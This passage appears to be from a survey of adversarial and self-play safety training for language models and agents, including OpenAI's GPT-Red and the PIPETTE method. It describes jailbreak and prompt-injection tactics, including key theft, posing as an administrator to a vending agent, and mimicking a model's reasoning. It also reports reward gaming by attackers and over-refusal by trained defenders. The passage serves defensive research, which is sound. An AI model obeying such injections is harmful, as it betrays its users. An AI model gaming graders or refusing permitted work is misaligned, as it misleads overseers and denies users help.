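The main comparison is between self-play and defender-only training, in which the model learns from a fixed set of prompts. Self-play alone made models worse at ordinary conversation, so the versions compared here also trained on the original model's answers to 30,000 harmless prompts. Each cell gives percentages for the original model, defender-only training and self-play, in that order. The first three columns show attack success rates per case, and the last shows the share of suspicious-looking but harmless requests that the model answered. DAN is a collection of human-written jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules.

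| Model | WildJailbreak | HarmBench attacks | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 / 65.5 / 53.9 | 26.5 / 19.3 / 17.8 | 51.7 / 32.8 / 33.0 | 99.2 / 98.5 / 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 / 56.6 / 48.9 | 27.8 / 15.9 / 16.1 | 39.0 / 21.4 / 22.2 | 99.2 / 99.2 / 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 / 50.5 / 37.2 | 13.1 / 8.4 / 6.4 | 21.7 / 10.4 / 10.6 | 99.2 / 98.8 / 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 / 25.9 / 21.4 | 25.9 / 13.7 / 14.4 | 54.0 / 23.0 / 23.9 | 98.4 / 94.1 / 93.6 |
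| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 99.1 / 43.2 / 24.0 | 65.4 / 26.0 / 22.1 | 93.7 / 45.2 / 39.6 | 99.2 / 89.4 / 80.6 |

Self-play beat defender-only training on WildJailbreak for all five models, by 4 to 19 points. But the training requests also came from WildJailbreak, so it is the test most like the training data. On DAN, self-play was no better for any of the four ordinary models. Self-play also made all five models refuse harmless requests more often, so some of the gain on WildJailbreak may come from general caution. Without the extra conversation training, self-play did better than defender-only training on DAN for the three Qwen models (4.0% against 12.2% at 14 billion parameters), so the conversation training may have reduced the benefit.

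The baseline may also have been too weak. All the training prompts began as plain requests, and only the attacker turned them into jailbreaks, so the defender-only models seem to have trained without any jailbreaks. In that case, the comparison shows that training on jailbreaks helps, but a frozen attacker could also supply them.

Harmless prompts didn't always prevent over-refusal. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning and the conversation training, Llama-3.1-8B failed on 2.4% of WildJailbreak attacks but answered only 52.8% of the harmless requests.

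In attacker-only training, where the defender is frozen, the attacker came to use one tactic for 86.3% of its attacks. Under self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. A tactic that works against a frozen defender keeps working, so training doesn't push the attacker to change it.

### A theorem about equilibrium

Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about games of this kind. A reward model gives each prompt $x$ and answer $y$ a score $r$, which is −1 if the answer is unsafe and between 0 and 1 if it is safe. The attacker's policy $\pi_A$ chooses prompts to lower the expected score, and the defender's policy $\pi_D$ chooses answers to raise it:

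$$\min_{\pi_A}\ \max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\ y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender answers every possible prompt safely, including prompts the attacker never sends.

To prove this, suppose the defender answers some prompt unsafely at equilibrium. An attacker who always sent that prompt would give the defender a score of −1, so the equilibrium attacker must do at least that well. But a plain refusal scores 0, so the defender would gain by switching to refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

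The proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which satisfies the theorem's conclusion but is useless. Liu and colleagues' actual game penalises such a defender. To connect the theorem to that game, they allow only valid policies, which rules out defenders that refuse harmless prompts, and say the theorem applies unchanged. But the proof as written fails under this restriction, because it switches to a defender that the restriction forbids. The proof can be repaired by assuming that every prompt has a safe, permitted answer and that the defender can choose its answer to each prompt separately. A real network, however, uses the same parameters for all prompts and can't always tell a disguised harmful request from a harmless one, so the repaired proof leaves out much of the difficulty.

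The proof also assumes the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, but language models sample their answers. For a sampling defender, the same argument shows only that the average score on every prompt is at least 0. If a good answer scores 0.5, the defender can answer a prompt unsafely a third of the time and still average 0. The defender would fix this weakness if the attacker exploited it, but the attacker gains nothing by exploiting it if the defender also averages 0 on some other prompt.

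In the theorem, "safe" means safe according to the reward model. If the reward model doesn't detect some kind of harm, training neither rewards the attacker for eliciting it nor penalizes the defender for producing it.

The theorem also doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their results suggest that it didn't, since the 14-billion-parameter model still failed on 37% of WildJailbreak attacks after self-play. They point out that almost all the defender's answers were harmless by the end of training. But defender-only training got there faster, and they attribute that result to overfitting. The summary of *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, a talk by one of them (Jaques, 2025), nevertheless claims much more than they prove, presenting the theorem as a guarantee that the defender can handle any adversarial prompt safely.

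### Two models with different goals

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) object to using one model as both attacker and defender. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is already unsafe as a defender, and that the two goals may interfere with each other. Their method, AdvGame, therefore trains a separate model for each role.

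They also object to giving the attacker the exact opposite of the defender's reward. The attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which counts as a failure but doesn't reveal a real weakness. In AdvGame, the attacker instead tries to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. It wins if the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Deflecting means offering safe, related information instead of what the user asked for. Gibberish neither complies nor deflects, so the attacker doesn't win by causing it.

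The judge picks the better of two answers, and both models learn from these choices with a loss like DPO's. Paulus and colleagues argue that a judge is more reliable at comparing answers than at scoring them one by one, which makes it harder for the models to exploit. The training examples come from versions of the two models that use a running average of their recent parameters, which keeps either model from changing too sharply in response to the other's last update.

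The next table gives attack success rates, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B with and without these features.

| Training | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| AdvGame, attacker does not improve | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| AdvGame, judge scores answers singly | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
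| AdvGame, no averaging of parameters | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |

The fixed attacker learned to format prompts correctly but not to jailbreak better. Training against it gave most of the benefit, and letting the attacker keep learning added 8 points on WildJailbreak, 5 on DAN and almost nothing on HarmBench. The type of judge and the averaging mattered more than whether the attacker kept learning. Without averaging, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak and HarmBench, so using separate models is not enough to beat Self-RedTeam on those benchmarks.

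AdvGame also held up fairly well against attacks run directly on the trained model. On Qwen, PAIR's success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2% and GCG's from 61.6% to 25.3%. The results on Llama-3.1-8B were more mixed. Attack success on DAN fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%, and the share of suspicious-looking harmless requests that the model answered dropped from 98.8% to 69.9%.

Two newer projects also train an attacker and a defender together. In *MAGIC* (2026), the attacker repeatedly rewrites requests while the defender learns to recognise and refuse them. In *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues extend this approach to agents that use tools. Their attacker constructs whole tasks that expose weaknesses in the defender's tool use, and the researchers report better robustness with no loss of general ability.

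### Giving the attacker a head start

GRPO was unstable in AdvGame. Rewards were erratic and the defender got worse over time, although Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have helped. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) got GRPO to work in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. They alternate very short rounds, training the attacker for ten steps and then the defender for ten.

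If both models start untrained, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The attacker's batches then often contain nothing but failures, which give GRPO no training signal. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore train the attacker alone first, against a frozen model. They also use graded rewards. A judge rates the defender's answer from 0 to 10 for relevance to the harmful goal ($a$), harmfulness ($c$) and detail ($d$), and the attacker's reward is

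$$\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

An answer rated 9, 8 and 6 earns 0.63, while an irrelevant answer earns 0 however harmful or detailed it is. The attacker gets a second reward for a coherent prompt that stays faithful to the goal. The method normalises the two rewards separately before adding them, so the one with the larger spread doesn't dominate the total.

They tested these choices by removing them one at a time, with three runs of each version. Attack success on WildJailbreak averaged 21.8% for the full method, 32.1% without the head start and 30.4% without separate normalisation. Those differences are uncertain because there were so few runs, and results without the head start had a standard deviation of 17 points. Switching sides after every step instead of every ten gave a similar average of 22.9%. Training stayed stable in every version, so none of these three features alone explains why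 GRPO worked here and not in AdvGame.

Their best defender, trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker, matched AdvGame's 4.7% on HarmBench but did worse on WildJailbreak (21.2%) and DAN (24.0%). They also report that it answered 93.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, compared with 81.2% for AdvGame's defender. This comparison is misleading because they took AdvGame's figure from its own paper, where the original Qwen model scored 82.4%, while the same model scored 95.6% in their own test. Each defender scored only one or two points below the original model when both were tested in the same paper.

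The attacker became repetitive. By the end it presented almost every request as research for a thriller or crime novel, and two methods for keeping its wording varied did not change this. GRPO rewards the attacker for whatever framing works and does not reward it for finding others. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that this narrowness explains the weak result on DAN. They stop training once the attacker's reward levels off, because the defender might overfit to the attacker's few tricks if training continued.

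### GPT-Red's training loop

OpenAI used self-play on a much larger scale for GPT-Red, an attacking model that it announced in July 2026 and keeps for internal use. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI spent about as much computation on its training as on the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. It mainly writes prompt injections. These include indirect ones, hidden in material that an agent reads, and direct ones, in which a chat message tries to override instructions of higher priority. As *GPT-Red* describes it, the training repeats seven steps:

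1. Pick a task for an agent, with its conversation and files, and pick a defender.
2. Choose where the attack will go, usually in the output of a tool, and give the attacker a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside server.
3. Let the attacker draft attacks, try them on the defender and submit one.
4. Check that the attack is valid, and give it a reward of 0 if it isn't.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task from that point.
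6. Reward the attacker for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting and finishing the user's task.
7. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

The attacker's and defender's rewards in step 6 don't have to be opposites. If an injection fails to steal the key but distracts the defender from its task, neither side has succeeded. Rewarding the defender for finishing its task also stops it from becoming safe by doing nothing, a failure that Chen and colleagues found in some versions of SecAlign.

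In step 3, the attacker can query the defender a limited number of times. It sometimes receives a record of everything the defender did in response, along with each token's probability. The queries let it refine an attack as a human tester would, and it learned to do so efficiently. In one case it wrote a program to test several wordings in parallel, and in another it worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the possible numbers. Only the final attack counts towards training.

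The validity checks in step 4 limit the attacker to what a real one could do. It may change one tool response or a few unprotected files, but not the user's instructions. Programs and language models check limits such as length and format. For jailbreaks, the checks also reject prompts that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for it to be translated. The attacker still found some loopholes. When a defender had been told not to use Unicode symbols, the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic grader counted as a violation. OpenAI's researchers say their attackers often exploit such ambiguous cases.

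### Why one defender was not enough

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, because one trick that worked on that defender was enough to earn the reward. OpenAI's researchers therefore trained the attacker against many defenders, chosen to be robust to different attacks, so that it had to find each one's weaknesses. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to its target. For the full run, the researchers used a suite of past models up to GPT-5.5.

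In smaller runs on direct injections, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and dipped when the defender learned to resist it. Early attacks included simple commands to ignore earlier instructions. The attacker later used more elaborate methods, such as text that imitates the defender's private reasoning so that the defender mistakes the attacker's plan for its own.

The same runs include the control that Self-RedTeam lacked. The researchers trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model, a frozen model that could query the defender, and an attacker trained by self-play. Self-play produced the fastest improvement and the highest final robustness on attacks held out from training. Together with AdvGame's fixed-attacker test, this is the best evidence that a defender gains more from an attacker that keeps learning than from one that only writes plausible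 attacks.

### What GPT-Red achieved

OpenAI's two headline figures measure different things, and the first measures how well GPT-Red attacks. In its announcement of *GPT-Red*, OpenAI compares it with human testers on scenarios that came from a public prompt-injection competition and were not used in its training. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. Part of this lead comes from being able to query the defender. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it couldn't query the defender and did much better when it could. OpenAI's researchers also caution that people may think of scenarios and kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

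GPT-Red also succeeded against a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to sell an expensive item for $0.50. It also got the agent to cancel another customer's order.

The second headline figure is the defender's failure rate: GPT-5.6 Sol, a production model, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI finished GPT-Red before using it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's training, so the two models were not partners in self-play, and this last stage was a single round of attack and repair. The figure is an average over attempts in environments held out from training, but GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same attacker. At this rate, 1,000 independent attempts would still have a 39% chance of at least one success, though the chance is lower if the failures are concentrated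 on a few prompts.

The following table sets these results beside the tests on indirect injections.

| Target and test | Source of the attacks | Held out from training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, competition scenarios | GPT-Red | Scenarios and goals | 84% of scenarios broken |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct injections | GPT-Red | Environments | 0.05% of attempts succeed |
| GPT-5.6, competition scenarios | GPT-Red, with queries | Scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeed |
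| GPT-5.6, hardest held-out tests | GPT-Red | The strongest attacks, some datasets, all agentic coding | 11% to almost 50% succeed |
| GPT-5.6, competition attacks | People | Attacks and scenarios | None succeed |

The fourth row gives the most reason for caution, because GPT-5.6 resisted only between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. The researchers sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each domain and the whole domain of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 generalised to attacks harder than any it had trained on, but much less completely than one would expect from the 0.05% figure. Only the last row uses a different attacker, and those attacks date from 2025 and were not adapted to GPT-5.6.

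### Progress or going in circles

Reward curves can't show whether self-play is making progress, because each side's reward depends on its current opponent. The attack success rate stays level if attacker and defender improve at the same pace, but it may also stay level if both keep returning to the same few tricks. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' main run, both sides' rewards rose and fell until about step 500, which could mean either a series of new attacks and defences or the same ones recurring.

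A better test is to save copies of both models during training and play old ones against new ones. If the attacker is forgetting, a late version will fail against early defenders that earlier attackers could beat. OpenAI's researchers ran this test on one of their direct-injection tasks. Later attackers did better against almost every version of the defender, so the attacker showed little sign of forgetting. Attackers trained without a learning defender did worse against defenders they hadn't trained on. The evidence on whether the defender forgets is less direct. Its robustness to held-out attacks rose fairly steadily during training, which would be unlikely if it kept losing earlier defences.

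This is the only direct measurement of forgetting among these projects. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARLAS, a method designed to avoid forgetting. An attacker learns to plant injections in what a web or tool-using agent reads, and the agent trains against every earlier version of the attacker as well as the latest. This approach resembles fictitious play, and the old attackers keep the agent from forgetting how to resist them. GPT-Red's population of defenders guards against a different failure by keeping the attacker from relying on one trick.

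ARLAS lowered attack success on AgentDojo and on BrowserGym, a set of web tasks, and its agents also completed more of their tasks than the original model did. According to the project's page, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, ARLAS keeps the old attackers to prevent cyclic learning. This explains the design but doesn't show how often agents would cycle without them.

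## Why do models overfit to the attacks they are trained on?

A model that still resists the attacks it was trained on may have learned the wrong thing from them. It can memorise the attacked training examples, so that the same kind of attack works on new examples. If the search used to generate attacks during training is weak, the model can learn to defeat only that search, and a stronger one breaks it even on its training data. It can also learn to resist a few types of attack without learning the general rule behind them, such as that instructions in a web page don't come from the user. Researchers had found the first two problems in image classifiers by 2020. The third is harder to detect and is probably the main worry for language models.

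### Memorising the attacked examples

Developers usually train an image classifier until it fits all its training images, because accuracy on new images tends to keep improving. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that training this long in adversarial training makes the network much more vulnerable to attacks on new images. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked the robust error, the share of images that a network misclassifies under attack. On test images, it fell to 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images was still falling. They named this robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tried.

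| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Lowest robust test error (%) | Robust test error at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 |

Early stopping recovers almost all of the robustness lost to overfitting. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images, measured the robust error on them during training and kept the best checkpoint. With a smaller network, that checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. Other standard remedies did worse when training ran to the end. Cutout, which blanks out a square of each image, ended at 48.8%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images, ended at 49.1%. Penalties on large weights ended at 53.0% or higher. Smoother learning-rate schedules smoothed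 the error curve but did not prevent overfitting.

Rice and colleagues also concluded that early stopping alone could match almost all the gains in robustness reported over the previous several years. The training method TRADES had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement. Ordinary adversarial training, stopped early, reached 42.3% with the same network and the same test attack. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of its schedule, its error was 50.6%.

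Memorisation may do more harm in adversarial training because the network has to fit a whole region around each training image. If an image is mislabelled, ordinary training only has to fit the wrong label at that one point, but adversarial training has to fit it to every image within 8/255, and some of those may be close to images that the network should classify differently. This is consistent with *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), which reports that robust overfitting is worse when training allows large pixel changes and much milder at 2/255.

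In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), about 10% of test images withstood attack at the best checkpoint but not at the last one, though the network still classified these images correctly when they were not attacked. Memorising noise seems to reduce how much an image can be altered before the network misclassifies it, without removing the network's ability to recognise the unaltered image.

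More training data largely solves the problem. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) added 20 million generated images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. With the added images, the best checkpoint came at the end of training instead of before epoch 90 of 400, and stopping early gained little. Bigger networks help less. Rice and colleagues found that they lower the robust error, but the gap between the best and final checkpoints remains.

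Robust overfitting isn't inevitable in theory either. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can fit its attacked training data perfectly and still do well on attacked test data, if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the perturbations are small enough. A language model trained against an attack generator keeps getting new prompts, which should also make this kind of memorisation less of a problem, provided the prompts really differ.

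### Defeating a weak search

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every batch needs a multi-step attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step instead. It moves every pixel by the full allowed amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is linear in the pixels over the allowed range. Suppose instead that the loss is 0.1 on the original image, rises to 2.0 once the pixels have moved by 3/255, and falls back to 0.1 at 8/255. FGSM moves the full 8/255 in one step and reaches a loss of 0.1, whereas an attack with several smaller steps would stop near the peak. A network can therefore lower its training loss by curving the loss surface so that the single step ends where the loss is low.

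Mądry and colleagues' one-step training gave no protection against a multi-step attack. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that this failure arrives suddenly during training, and called it catastrophic overfitting. Their one-step training on CIFAR-10 ended with 0.0% accuracy under a strong attack, but stopping before the collapse preserved 38.9%. Starting the single step from a random point within the allowed range prevented the collapse and gave 46.1%, about the same as Mądry and colleagues' multi-step training. With a longer step, accuracy fell to 0.0% again.

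Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded the collapse in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around epoch 23, accuracy under a multi-step attack dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under single-step FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Within an epoch, the average cosine between the loss gradient at each image and the gradient at a random nearby point fell from 0.95 to 0.05. A single gradient step was therefore no longer a reliable way to find a strong attack.

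Wong and colleagues suggested that the network overfits to a restricted set of perturbations, which would explain why random starts help. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running a multi-step attack that could only use the corners of the allowed range, where every pixel moves by the full amount. Training on these less varied attacks worked just as well (50.6% against 50.5%). Random starts help because they make the average perturbation shorter, and a straight-line approximation is more accurate over a short distance. Shortening the FGSM step did as well as a random start. Neither method removes the problem, since random starts only raised the largest workable pixel change from 6/255 to 9/255.

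The same paper proposes GradAlign, which penalises differences in gradient direction between an image and nearby points. GradAlign prevented the collapse in runs of up to 200 epochs but made one-step training about three times slower. Robustness on test images still declined slightly in long runs, so the paper treats robust overfitting as a separate problem.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network every 100 batches, along with a running average of its recent weights. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights stayed robust throughout. When Pan shifted the weights in a straight line from the averaged values to the collapsed ones, about three quarters of the robustness disappeared, but the training loss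 stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. Training therefore has almost no gradient along this path to pull the weights back.

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops by more than 8 points. A more elaborate one-step method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without this rule and in none of four with it, though Pan points out that four runs without a collapse are still consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The result is also sensitive to timing. In one run, a threshold of 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch, and final accuracy under attack was 7.9% instead of 50.6%. Resetting doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts too.

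FGSM uses the correct label to compute each perturbation, so the perturbation can carry a clue to the label. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a collapsed network has learned to rely on this clue, much as a backdoored model responds to a hidden trigger. After the collapse, networks classified attacked training images at least as accurately as unaltered ones. Adding a training term that pushes each perturbation away from the average for its class raised final accuracy under a ten-step attack from 0% to 34%. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on unaltered images fixed the problem only briefly. This account and Pan's may both be right, because Pan describes how the weights move and Zhao and colleagues describe what the network does afterwards.

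Language models also pick up accidental marks of an attack, such as the fixed position of SecAlign's training injections.

### Thousands of copies of a few tricks

Attack generators trained by reinforcement learning tend to become repetitive, which is called mode collapse. The crime-novel framings in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment are an example. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) explain in *PISmith* how this happens when the target has a strong defence against prompt injection. Nearly every attempt fails, so GRPO reinforces the exact wording of the few that succeed. The attacker then writes more and more similar prompts, which makes it less likely to find other kinds of attack.

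PISmith, their attack generator, has two remedies. The first is a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the attacker spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The bonus applies only when entropy is low, and it is largest when few attacks succeed. The second multiplies the GRPO score of each successful attack by

$$1 + (\gamma_{\max}-1)\,\frac{\tau-\bar r}{\tau}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average success rate and $\tau$ is a threshold above which the multiplier is 1. If $\gamma_{\max}$ is 5 and the success rate is half the threshold, a success counts three times as much as usual.

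RL-Hammer, an earlier attack generator by Wen and colleagues (2025), trains against an undefended and a defended model together so that some attacks succeed from the start. Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding attacks for differing from one another, measuring the difference by shared word sequences or by the distance between embeddings.

All these measures of variety are based on the text of the attacks. An attack that falsely tells an agent its task is complete can mention a bank transfer in one version and a calendar entry in another, in formal or casual English. These versions would score as quite different attacks, but a model that had learned to distrust false claims of completion would resist them all. According to *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), RL-Hammer's designers reported that their attacker earned the variety reward by changing capital letters and wording or by adding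 irrelevant text. PISmith's entropy bonus also shrinks once attacks start to succeed, which is when repeating a successful trick becomes worthwhile.

### More successful attacks, weaker defenders

He et al. asked whether the attack generator that breaks more tasks also provides better training data. They ran two generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, for 250 steps against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 560 tasks from AgentDyn, a test for agents that use tools. Each task pairs a user's request with an attacker's goal. On Qwen, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. On Llama the rates were closer, at 27.32% for PISmith and 25.18% for RL-Hammer.

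The researchers then trained each model on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy the actions that the original model took when no injection was present. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own actions and receives a reward only if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the injected one.

They tested the trained models on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks not used in training. The first, ChatInject, is a static attack that imitates chat markers. The other two, TAP and a genetic search, rewrite an injection up to about 250 times per task. The table gives the worst-case attack success rate (ASR), which is the highest of the three rates for each case, with the number of broken tasks in brackets.

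| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defender in three of the four settings, all except supervised fine-tuning on Qwen. But two of the four differences are only one task, and another is two tasks. Only the gap in the first row, 19 against 11, is large, and even a gap of that size would occur by chance about one time in twelve if the two defenders were equally good. Breaking twice as many training tasks therefore brought no clear benefit to the defender.

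The 40 tasks are also unusually hard. He and colleagues chose them from those that static attacks had already broken on the undefended Qwen3-4B, ten from each of AgentDojo's four areas. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) rightly calls the result a stress test on known weak spots. Because the tasks were chosen using Qwen, they are a less suitable test for Llama. The genetic search broke undefended Llama on only 17.5% of them. After reinforcement learning on the two collections, Llama's worst-case attack success rates were 25.0% and 27.5%, so the training may not have helped it at all.

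### Rewarding new strategies

To test whether the generators were repeating themselves, He and colleagues needed a measure that ignores wording. Theirs has four steps:

1. A language model reads each successful injection and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out details of the task.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a vector.
3. An algorithm finds 32 components, called strategy primitives, from which it can rebuild all the vectors using only a few primitives for each.
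4. For a new injection, a second language model grades from 1 to 5 how fully the closest primitives account for it. Rescaling the grade to run from 0 to 1 gives the Explainability Score (ES).

The third step is known as sparse dictionary learning. If the columns of $X$ are the descriptions, the columns of $D$ the primitives and $\Gamma$ the amounts of each primitive in each description, it solves

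$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\ \tfrac12\|X-D\Gamma\|_F^2+\alpha\|\Gamma\|_{1,1}$$

The first term measures the error in rebuilding the descriptions, and the second keeps most of the amounts at zero.

He and colleagues built dictionaries from each tool's attacks as training went on and scored them on ChatInject's attacks, which neither tool had seen. The score should have kept rising if a tool was still finding new strategies, but RL-Hammer's levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stalled or fell after the first 50 steps.

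The falling score is odd because each dictionary was built from all the attacks found so far, and a growing collection can't lose strategies. He et al. suggest that repeated attacks crowd out rare ones when the algorithm chooses its 32 primitives. The ES would then measure how evenly a collection covers the strategies as well as how many it contains. Evenness may still matter, since a defender also learns less from a strategy that makes up a tiny share of its training data. However, nobody has checked the grader against human judgement.

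PIPETTE, their own system, uses the score as a reward. An injection earns

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \Phi\,(1-\text{ES})$$

where $\Phi$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. A successful attack with a grade of 2 has an ES of 0.25 and earns 0.75. A successful copy of a known strategy earns nearly nothing extra, and so does gibberish, because it fails. The attacker also gets the usual reward for success, which has twice the weight. Every 25 steps the system rebuilds the dictionary. It keeps the old entries, so the attacker can't earn the bonus again by returning to an old trick, and adds only new ones with an ES below 0.5.

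This attacker broke 70.54% of the training tasks on Qwen and 41.07% on Llama, more than PISmith did. Its dictionaries scored about 0.60 and 0.77 on the ChatInject attacks. Training on its collection gave the lowest worst-case ASR in all four settings: 20.0% on Qwen and 10.0% on Llama with reinforcement learning, and 2.5% on Qwen and 5.0% on Llama with supervised fine-tuning.

### Resisting attacks and still finishing the task

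A model can also have a low attack success rate because it often stops before finishing a task. The next table shows benign utility, the percentage of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks a model completes when there is no attack, after each kind of training. Before training, benign utility was 61.9% for Qwen and 40.2% for Llama.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
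|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 49.5 | 53.6 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 54.6 | 60.8 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE's own method | – | – | 64.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.5 | 16.5 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 29.9 | 25.8 | 35.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE's own method | – | – | 41.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced the most robust models in the earlier comparison, but on Llama it also cut the number of completed tasks by more than half when the training data came from either of the older collections. He et al. think the fine-tuned models learned to stop whenever data contained anything phrased as a command. Reinforcement learning has a different weakness. Its reward is zero whether the agent obeys the injection or merely fails to finish the user's task, and a single score for a whole series of actions doesn't identify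 which action was wrong.

PIPETTE's defensive half therefore adds two things to reinforcement learning. Before each action, the agent must check whether the latest data contains instructions, and whether every planned tool call serves the user's request. A judge rewards it for doing so. The other addition is a reward for individual tokens. During training, the developer knows which text is the injection, so the system can compute the probability of each token $y$ twice, once with a hint $z^+$ to ignore the injection and once with a hint $z^-$ to obey it:

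$$r_{\text{tok}}(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid H,z^+)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid H,z^-)}$$

Here $H$ is everything the agent has read and done so far. If a token has a probability of 0.6 with the safe hint and 0.1 with the unsafe one, its reward is $\log 6 \approx 1.8$, and training makes it more likely. (The system first subtracts the batch average and caps the result.)

On Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks without either addition already reduced ChatInject's success rate from 46.2% to 3.6%. The checks lowered it to 2.4%, and the token reward lowered it to 1.4%. The token reward had a larger effect on benign utility, which rose from 60.8% to 64.9%. That is four more completed tasks out of 97, so the gain may be partly luck.

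The full system also did well against adaptive attacks on larger models. The table compares it with Meta-SecAlign and with SecOPD, which trains a model to act as it would if the injection had been removed. Attack success is measured per case on the same 40 tasks, and all figures are percentages.

| Model and defence | TAP | Genetic search | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | 7.5 | 17.5 | 40.2 |
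| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 2.5 | 12.5 | 29.9 |
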